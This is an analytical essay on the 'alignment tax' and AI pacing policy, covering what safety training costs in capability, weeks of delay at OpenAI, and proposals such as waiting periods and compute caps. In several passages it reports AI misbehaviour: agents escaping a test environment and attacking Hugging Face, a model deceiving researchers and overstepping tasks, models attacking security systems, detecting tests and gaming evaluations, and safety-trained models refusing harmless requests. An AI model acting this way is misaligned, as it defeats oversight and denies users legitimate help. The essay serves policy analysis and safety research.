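AI may speed up safety research as well as capability research. Developers take this possibility seriously, and the speaker in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, addressing staff at Anthropic, called it a topic dear to many of them. The effect on the delay depends on which kind of research speeds up more. In this invented example, capability work takes 24 months, safety work adds another 12 afterwards, and AI makes some of the work ten times faster:

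| What AI speeds up | Capability work | Safety work afterwards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | 12 months | 50% |
| Both | 2.4 months | 1.2 months | 50% |
| Only capability work | 2.4 months | 12 months | 500% |
| Only safety work | 24 months | 1.2 months | 5% |

If AI speeds up both equally, Yudkowsky's percentage stays the same but the delay falls from a year to about five weeks, which a government would have little reason to object to. The third row shows the dangerous case, because a careful company would have to wait a year while a reckless rival finished in under three months.

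Capability research may well speed up first, because its results are easier to score. An AI can try thousands of changes to a training method and keep the ones that raise a test result, whereas a high score on a safety test may mean only that the model has learned to pass it. Governments could counter this by paying for safety tests that an unsafe model is less likely to pass, and for enough compute to run automated safety research.

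People also have to be able to trust the results. If an AI finds a new jailbreak, anyone can check that it works. But a misaligned AI could deliberately leave a flaw in an argument that its successor is safe, so human experts would have to go through the argument themselves, at human speed.

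## What safety work has cost in performance and time

Researchers have trained the same model with and without safety work and tested both versions. These experiments mostly measure what the model does worse after the safety work. Companies have also held models back and sometimes announced for how long, which shows how much time was lost. Nobody has been able to compare how long it takes to build a safe superintelligence and an unsafe one.

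Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a model to refuse harmful requests. The training took ten minutes on eight chips and cut the model's score on reasoning tests by almost half.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI measured the alignment tax in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate answers written by contractors, then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from human feedback. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

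InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension, French-to-English translation and choosing a sensible ending for a short passage. Ouyang and colleagues, who ran the project, greatly reduced these declines by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into InstructGPT's training. The resulting model beat GPT-3 at choosing endings but still trailed it on reading comprehension and translation. People liked its answers as much as those of the version trained without the added text.

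The extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Hiring about 40 contractors and collecting their judgements probably delayed the project more than the computing did.

Later researchers found similar losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports Lin and colleagues' finding that models lost some of their skill at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions after training from human feedback. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which blends a model's parameters from before and after the training. The survey nevertheless defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes.

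### Safety training in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and science. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They tried two sets of responses. Those in the first set contain a short, fixed phrase of reasoning followed by a refusal. Those in the second, called SafeChain, contain long reasoning before the answer.

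| Version of the model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe by this measure, but they erased all the gains from reasoning training and left the model reasoning worse than before that training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only seven points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. For each point of harmful answers removed, the model lost about a quarter of a point of reasoning with SafeChain, compared with half a point with the short refusals.

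The loss in performance also depended on where the safety data came from. A DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain responses, and when Huang and colleagues used them to train another DeepSeek model, it lost only one point on a test of graduate-level science. Two models with different reasoning training lost seven and eight points. The one that lost eight, LIMO, also gave slightly more harmful answers afterwards.

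Huang and colleagues suspected that safety training would reduce a model's performance less if the data resembled the model's own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a smaller model, s1.1-7B, in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model rewrite existing safety examples in its own words, kept the original wherever a rewrite rambled or discussed the instructions, and trained the model on the resulting set. Before any safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and gave safe responses 38.3% of the time.

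| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, model's own wording | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, model's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

For the short refusals, rewording cut the loss from 39 points to nine but lowered safety by about three points. It helped much less with STAR-1, a dataset whose answers include reasoning based on a written safety policy. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. They suggest that the model could already recognize harmful requests and that the training mostly activated this ability. If so, much of the damage in these experiments came from training on far more unfamiliar text than the model needed to learn to refuse.

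### Keeping the reasoning intact

Sun, Liu and colleagues (*SAVeR²*, 2026) came close to removing the performance loss. They mixed mathematics, coding and general problems into the safety training, much as Ouyang and colleagues had mixed in GPT-3's original training text, and corrected each training step so that it didn't undo what the model had learned about reasoning.

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each with a direction. Call the direction that improves safety g and the one that improves reasoning r. If the two point partly against each other, their product g·r is negative, and a step towards safety makes reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues then replace g with

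g − (g·r / |r|²) × r

which removes the conflicting part and leaves the rest alone. Suppose that reasoning improves to the east, so r = (1, 0), and safety improves three units to the west and four to the north, so g = (−3, 4). Then g·r = −3, and the corrected step is (0, 4). The model moves four units north and gives up the westward part.

When a training step toward safety would work almost directly against reasoning, the method removes most of that step. It therefore also picks the reasoning problems that conflict least with safety. The protection for reasoning is approximate because the calculation assumes very small steps, and it covers only the skills that the practice problems represent.

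| Model size (parameters) | Safety score before | Safety score after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 65.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

All three are DeepSeek models. Five other methods that Sun and colleagues tried on the 7-billion-parameter model lowered its general ability by 2 to 5.6 points. They also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, and its score on a test of whether both its reasoning and its answers were safe rose from 38% to 73%.

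The small differences in general ability mean little because one of the five tests in the average is a mathematics competition with only 30 questions. One more right answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points, which is as much as the 7-billion-parameter model lost. Some individual test scores also changed more than the average did. The same model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, while its scores on the other four tests rose slightly or stayed the same.

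A more serious problem, which the ability scores don't measure, is that safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. On three collections of such requests, the 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5% before safety training and 48% after it. Extra training on harmless requests lowered this to 22%, but safety also fell from 99% to 96%. Judging by its safety scores, the version in the table did not have this extra training. Even if a model solves problems as well as before, refusing nearly half of these requests makes it substantially less useful to customers.

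These experiments differ too much in their models and tests to show a trend, although the loss was 31 points in early 2025 and less than one in late 2026. STAR-1 training, for example, lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points and that of a DeepSeek model of the same size by four. The experiments do show that an early, crude method can greatly overstate the necessary loss. Huang and colleagues also added safety as a separate final stage, whereas OpenAI now applies alignment techniques across more stages of training its most capable models.

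### A loss on purpose

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot deliberately weakened the model by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data and from the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning. In a company test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81% and an unfiltered version scored 90.5%, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report citing Reuters.

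Moonshot intended the 9.5-point loss, which most comparisons would count as a cost. It planned to publish the model's weights, and anybody who downloads them can run the model without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Moonshot can't withdraw downloaded copies or monitor their use. Teaching the model a skill it never learned is harder than undoing its refusal to use one it already has, though a determined attacker could still train it on hacking material.

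Filtering only modestly reduced the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the previous Kimi model scored 33% on hacking. The new model would have scored 57.5 points higher without filtering, which removed about a sixth of that gain. The weights Moonshot published are therefore still much better at hacking than its earlier ones.

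The alignment tax here would be any loss of skills that Moonshot wanted to keep. The company says it preserved general programming ability, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that most of its announcement lists gains on other benchmarks, but those gains are measured against the older model. Measuring this tax would require comparing the filtered and unfiltered versions on ordinary programming as well. Filtering also makes the model less useful to defenders, since a company looking for holes in its own software needs much the same skill as an attacker.

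### Weeks of delay at OpenAI

Most of the recent evidence on lost time comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment in summer 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development, and that it would slow the work until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of such abilities.

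OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which says the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "several weeks". Customers began to get the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, in early September. If the model couldn't have been ready before 7 August, its release slipped by about four weeks at most.

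OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, although it had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent and that the company needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying when a task is hard, as customers want, may also keep trying when it meets a restriction.

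Customers who would have had the 6.1 model in October waited between a few days and two months for its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. OpenAI said that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, but it didn't say by how much.

OpenAI also held models back in earlier years:

| What OpenAI delayed | Reason it gave | Length |
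|---|---|---|
| Full version of GPT-2, 2019 | Possible misuse | Nearly nine months after it announced the model |
| GPT-4, released in 2023 | Making it safer and more aligned | Six months of work before release |
| An open-weight model, 2025 | More safety tests | About three weeks |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models, 2026 | Stronger containment and monitoring | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run, 2026 | Same | More than two weeks |
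| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Possible critical hacking abilities | About four weeks at most |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Failed alignment tests | Up to two months until GPT-6.2 Astra |

The delays of 2026 overlapped, so adding them up would count some weeks twice. The delay figures also measure different things. OpenAI held GPT-2 back for nine months after building it, which delayed other people's use of the model much more than OpenAI's own research. The six months for GPT-4 are the time OpenAI spent on safety work, some of which also made the model more useful.

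### What the weeks leave out

A release date is little evidence of a delay unless we also know when the company would otherwise have released the model. OpenAI hasn't published that information for Astra. Nobody outside the company knows whether it made GPT-6.2 by repairing the 6.1 model or was working on GPT-6.2 anyway. If it was, shelving 6.1 may not have delayed GPT-6.2 at all.

Converting weeks into a percentage adds another uncertainty. Four weeks is 8% of a one-year project and 15% of a six-month one. Both are far below the 50% in Yudkowsky's claim, but that claim is about an aligned superintelligence, which Astra isn't. Astra may also have shared years of research with earlier models.

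The stated delays also cover only part of the work that was held up. OpenAI moved safety and alignment experiments into its more secure environments first, and many other experiments were still on hold on 18 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller training runs. It described the cost and delay to frontier research as "great". Customers would notice the effect only later, if the missing experiments would have improved a future model.

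Some of the delay should not recur. Once a company has isolated its computers and built a monitoring system, the next project can reuse them. But monitoring uses compute for as long as it runs. OpenAI estimates this at roughly 20% of the inference compute (used to run models rather than train them) being monitored. If a team had a fixed supply of compute, needed all of it for running models and monitored everything, the same work would take about 20% longer. Real projects would slow by less, since they also use compute for training and spend time on other things.

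OpenAI may soon add another kind of recurring delay. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The delay will depend on how much evidence the documents need. An argument based on existing tests might take days, but one that needs new experiments could take months.

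Companies also choose which delays to announce, and they have more reason to publicize a postponement that makes them look responsible than one that reveals a troubled model. The published cases could therefore overstate or understate how much safety work delays releases. OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but it has a reason to stress this harm because it wants its rivals to adopt the same rules.

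### When safety work improves the product

The net delay from safety work can be shorter than the weeks a developer spends on it, because some of the work also makes the model more capable or gets people to use it sooner.

In the best-known example, people preferred answers from the smallest version of InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training from human feedback had helped users more than making the model over 100 times larger.

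How much of this was safety work is debatable. During training, OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with avoiding harm. It asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The example therefore provides little evidence about training a model to decline what a user wants.

Astra may be a more relevant case. OpenAI reports that it was both more capable and better behaved than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company designed hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks. OpenAI partly credits more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning. Better grading helps with both safety and usefulness because a model rewarded for cheating learns to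 cheat, which is dangerous in a hacking agent and useless to someone who wanted a working program.

OpenAI says the improvement came from several long-running projects, so the weeks of delay can't account for all of it. OpenAI also warned that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, and at first it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

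Safety can also bring in customers without improving a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. Tsoy's model of companies that build services on an AI model includes this effect. In it, a company's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = a + b/n^β

where n is the amount of safety training data, b measures how expensive accidents are, and β how quickly data reduces them. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the accident cost, and the company can then sell more. Any usefulness that the model gives up for the sake of safety is part of a, which doesn't grow with more data. Tsoy assumes this; it is not a finding. The assumption suits everyday faults, where a company can mix in examples that preserve the model's skills, but the harmless requests that Sun and colleagues' model refused are a reminder that more safety training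 can also reduce a model's usefulness.

### What safety tests measure

If safety and capability often improve together, a rising safety score may only reflect a more capable model. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety tests they examined closely followed general capability.

Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents higher scores on a safety test as progress on safety, even though those scores rise with general capability. They recommend that designers of safety tests publish each test's correlation with capability, and that researchers concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

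Newer results suggest that the relationship also depends on how a model became more capable. Before any safety training, the three DeepSeek models that Sun and colleagues tested got safer as they got larger:

| Model size (parameters) | General ability | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 31.0 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 44.0 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 65.8 |

Huang and colleagues found the opposite when capability came from reasoning training. All four models in this table grew out of the same 32-billion-parameter model:

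| Model | Graduate-level science score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| LIMO | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| s1.1 | 58.6% | 60.4% |

Seven models are too few to establish a rule, and the safety tests differ, but the results suggest that a funder can't rely on a test's correlation from 2024. Most recent gains in AI have come from training after the initial stage, and Ren and colleagues' models had much less of that training.

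Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A more capable model could therefore score better on safety because it detected the test. This would look like safetywashing in the data, but it would be worse, since the model might be no safer.

### Smaller delays and mislabelled money

The overlap can shorten a delay or turn it into a time saving. Suppose a developer spends eight weeks training an agent not to cheat on its tasks. If this saves five weeks of dealing with customers' complaints about fake results, the net delay is three weeks. If it saves ten weeks, the developer finishes two weeks earlier than it otherwise would have.

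Because of the same overlap, government money labelled as safety funding can pay for gains in capability, and bring forward the abilities that worried the government in the first place. To see what it is funding, a government should compare each model with its own earlier version rather than with other models. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model gained 28 points in safety and half a point in general ability, so almost all of the improvement was in safety. A funder could ask for both scores before and after the work, on the same starting model, along with the share of harmless requests that each version refuses. This would reveal when an applicant had simply started with a better model, though it wouldn't detect a technique that another company later adapts to make its own models more capable.

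A government is less likely to replace company money if it funds work that doesn't raise a model's commercial value, such as removing dangerous knowledge. But developers are then slower to use the results, unless a law requires them to or the research makes the loss in performance small enough to ignore.

### Costs at higher capability

All these performance losses and delays come from systems that nobody has shown would be safe if they were more capable. Most of the experiments on reasoning models tested ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured whether they refuse harmful questions. Training a model to refuse may take only ten examples. Getting a system more intelligent than its developers to pursue what they intend, when it could hide a different aim, is a different task, and nobody knows how long it would take or how much it would reduce performance.

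OpenAI's experience in September 2026 suggests that the delays and performance losses from safety work can recur with each new model. On September 1 the company called Astra its most aligned model to date, and by September 28 it had shelved Astra's successor for failing its alignment tests. OpenAI expects that the models after Astra "will demand more of us". A few weeks' delay and a few lost points may therefore be enough to make present systems acceptable, but making much more capable ones safe, which is what Yudkowsky's claim concerns, could require far longer delays and larger performance losses.

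## How much delay different ways of slowing development would buy

Proposals to slow AI development are hard to compare because people often use "the delay" to mean three different things: the extra time safety research may need, the time a policy would add, and the time a country can lose before a rival overtakes it. If safety research needs three more years, a rule that delays dangerous AI by two months does little by itself. If the nearest rival is eight months behind, a country that slows down alone for three years will probably lose its lead long before the research is finished.

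### How much time safety research needs

Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models sometimes cheat and deceive, so researchers can study the failures they want to prevent.

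Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems help build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no worse aligned, could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

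The AI Futures Project thinks a year or two is far too short. Its researcher Eli Lifland writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doesn't believe the field is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI does some of the research.

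Amodei and Lifland may differ partly because they have different goals. Cutting a 40% risk to 20% would reduce it greatly, but 20% is still not a very small risk. They also disagree about how hard the problem is. Amodei wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he put much less emphasis on international agreement than Lifland does.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and companies in several countries then develop AI slowly and in public. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

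Alignment is only one use for those years. AI Futures Project also fears that a tiny group of people would control the first superintelligence and could use it to take over the world, even if it were perfectly aligned. Plan A therefore gives dozens of companies time to catch up with the leaders. It also gives governments more time to prepare for job losses.

Both estimates are judgements. Amodei doesn't calculate his year or two, and Plan A gives specific dates because a scenario needs them. It calls itself a recommendation, not a prediction. Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote Plan A, had earlier tried to relate time to risk in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). His plans allow ten years for safety work if countries cooperate closely, one to three years with less political will, and two to nine months with even less. His estimates of the chance of an AI takeover,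 which are also judgements, are 7% in the ten-year case and 75% if developers make almost no dedicated effort.

### A model of AI that improves AI

The delay a policy produces is somewhat easier to estimate, because it requires a forecast of AI progress but not of how hard alignment is. The AI Futures Project has a model for this, which works roughly as follows:

1. A developer divides its compute among experiments, AI agents that do research, and training runs.
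2. The experiments and the work of human and AI researchers produce better algorithms.
3. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find.
4. Better algorithms and more compute produce a more capable AI, which does more and better research in step 2.

Progress accelerates if AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. To estimate the effect of a policy, the modellers run the model with and without it and compare when each run reaches two milestones. The first is full automation of AI research, when AI matches the best human researchers in the field, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

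Forecasts of AI progress without any policy to slow it changed a lot in 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. After seeing this, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project came to expect full automation of AI research in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress had previously put the chance of full automation before 2029 at only 50%.

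### Waiting periods and postponed training

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. It is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

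Lifland reports these median delays from the model:

| Policy | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

A waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The effect grows as progress speeds up. If AI researchers become twice as productive every six months, using a 60-day-old model reduces a developer's productivity by about a fifth. If they become twice as productive every month, the reduction is three-quarters. This is why the delay to the later milestone is longer than the wait.

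In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They concluded that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he wants.

The mathematician Olle Häggström did a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumed six more generations of models before humans lose control, and no progress during each 14-day wait. That gives a total delay of 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Research would continue during each wait, so the actual delay would probably be shorter.

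Postponing one pretraining run achieves so little because almost all other work continues, as researchers go on running experiments, improving algorithms and training the developer's existing models by reinforcement learning. The postponed run also benefits from the better algorithms. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 23% more out of the same compute. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but a better estimate would probably still be much less than six weeks. OpenAI's two-week stop to reinforcement learning in August differed because it interrupted work on the models the company was about to release.

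### How uncertain the estimates are

All these medians come from wide ranges of possible delays. Lifland also assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. A law that covered only major new models would have less effect.

One uncertain assumption can change the projected date more than any of these policies. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adapts the AI Futures model to distinguish two AI research skills. One is predicting which small experiments will also work at large scale. The other is judging whether a better test score means that a model is more useful in practice, which is harder to learn because the feedback is slow and unreliable. In the adapted model, AI can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027 if it improves at both skills equally fast. If it improves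 at the harder skill only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029, which is a delay of 20 months and four times the longest delay in the table.

A waiting period would have no effect in the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In that model, better algorithms depend on compute for experiments, and AI researchers don't speed them up. If compute grew half as fast, the length of task that AI can complete would double every 14 months instead of the current seven. The best policy therefore depends on whether AI researchers or chips contribute more to progress. METR's estimate suggests that AI researchers already matter a lot, at least at one company.

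### Limits on research compute

A limit on compute for capability research would slow developers down more than a waiting period, and it would free compute for safety research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly disclose how they use their compute, have an auditor check the figures, and then move compute away from capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 would delay the start of explosive AI self-improvement by about a year.

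They illustrate the change with a slightly looser limit of 20%:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including training on customers' data | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that adds little to capabilities, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean's cap would give safety research both more time and more resources. Suppose dangerous AI is a year away and the cap delays it by another year. Safety research would get at most 4% of one year's compute without the cap, but could get 11% a year for two years with it. That is 5.5 times as much in total, even if the developer buys no more chips. The field would still need enough researchers to use the compute well, and public grants could help most with that.

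Larsen and Dean think even a year of delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that time to negotiate a longer slowdown.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests a stricter division. Developers would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. They would also have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with some exceptions. This would discourage them from passing off capability research as safety research, because they would pay for the compute and their competitors would get the results for free. The same kind of spillover usually discourages companies from funding safety research.

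A developer would be reluctant to use its newest methods in experiments that it had to publish, so the safety research might reveal less about the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting at about 5% and raising the share once the rules seem to work.

A fixed cap and a waiting period also slow development at different stages. The cap works immediately, but most of the delay comes while AI is still relatively weak. A waiting period causes little delay at first and more once AI does most of the research. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is more valuable later, when progress is more dangerous and researchers have more capable models to study and to help them. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a cap as about equal to a waiting period or slightly better, and recommends combining the two if politics allows.

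The waiting period could be much longer than Amodei proposes. In August the AI Futures Project suggested barring developers from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. The public would often have a model before the developer's own research teams could use it. It would also take longer before a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

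### Checking that a developer has slowed down

Most ways of slowing development depend on knowing what a developer does with its compute. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this is true even of a waiting period. A developer could obey the rule on the computers that auditors watch and break it on others.

The website edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that developers make a disclosure every two weeks. They would log each computing job, who ran it and how long it took, and AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs. Developers would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects classified as something other than capability research, so that outsiders could check the classification.

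Dean and Larsen describe this basic version as too weak to verify a slowdown, because developers would have strong reasons to cheat. For example, a developer might buy training data from an outside company that had used its own compute to generate it. Dean and Larsen think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a developer that reported using 15% for capability research could really be using 21%. The slowdown would be smaller than planned, but still substantial for a developer that started at 66%.

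### The Institute for Progress plan

The Institute for Progress, or IFP, a think tank in Washington, prefers to wait for evidence before slowing anything. Its 2026 plan asks the government and developers to specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks. If a developer crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to one of two uses:

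- **Wider use of existing AI,** by serving more customers and developing new applications.
- **Safety,** through research on AI models themselves or through better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

IFP gives no estimate of the delay. If no developer crossed a threshold, there would be no delay. Even if one did, AI might improve much faster than it does today, which IFP would accept as long as the most dangerous research slowed down.

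The plan's main attraction is that people with different forecasts could agree to it. Someone who doubts that AI will ever improve itself quickly can accept a rule that applies only if it does. The plan's main weakness is that officials might recognise the danger too late. In August 2026, IFP found mixed evidence of faster progress, because Anthropic's tests showed it but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI did not. METR reported its twofold speedup just three months later.

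Thresholds also require difficult judgements about risk. Lifland supports letting the government block dangerous models, but he prefers compute caps to rules that depend on a safety assessment. An auditor can measure compute more easily than the chance of a catastrophe. However, a cap also slows safe research and doesn't reward developers for finding safer ways to build AI.

IFP wants the government to prepare now by budgeting at least $84m a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, more than eight times the $10m that Congress allowed it in 2024. It also wants public research programmes and donor-funded prizes for ways to verify how a data centre uses its chips, a field in which barely 50 people work worldwide. Such research would make it easier for developers or countries to agree to slow down, so a modest amount of public money could help to delay development even though the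 research wouldn't align any AI system.

### How large the lead is

When a country slows its own developers, others may catch up. Estimates of the American lead differ because they compare different things:

| Who is behind | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers, by capability | 4 to 8 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chinese developers, if American ones stopped completely | About a year to catch up | AI Futures Project |
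| Chinese and open-weight models, by past trends | About 8 months | IFP |

The eight-month lag matters for misuse as well as for the race with China, because no waiting period or cap can withdraw published weights. IFP expected a model as capable as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with much stronger hacking skills than earlier ones, to be widely available to Chinese organisations by the end of 2026. That left the United States about four months to strengthen its defences. IFP also estimates that AI's hacking skills double roughly every five months, so defenders would have to keep catching up.

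If American developers stopped, China would need longer than the present gap to catch up because it would have less to copy. Much of its progress comes from training on American models' answers and using American algorithms. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, but years or even decades through an international agreement.

A 60- to 90-day wait is well within that limit, and a 15% cap would use up about all of it. Amodei's year or two is at the limit or beyond it. If Lifland is right that making the risk very small takes many years, doing so would require China's cooperation.

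### Acting without China

Supporters of acting alone have several replies to the worry about China. The AI Futures Project suggests that China might slow down too, since it also has reason to fear an accident. If it doesn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. American developers could also use the time to improve their security. At present, a foreign government might be able to steal a powerful model soon after an American company trains it, in which case racing ahead would gain the United States very little.

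*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is its chips, which give it about nine times China's computing power. A leading US developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. It could therefore give up much of its research compute and still keep pace with that counterpart.

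Parrack's numbers can be used to estimate the effect of the 15% cap. Suppose both developers now use 66% of their compute for capability research, and only the American one cuts its share to 15%. It would have about 0.8 times as much research compute as its rival, and its research would be about 10% slower. An eight-month lead would shrink by little more than a month each year.

That calculation leaves out copying. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with far less compute, which suggests that they gain a lot by imitation, and they would keep gaining as long as they were behind. China might also pool its compute in a single project while American companies continued to compete. The whole argument also depends on export controls keeping advanced chips out of China. If those controls failed, the United States could lose its advantage just as it had slowed down.

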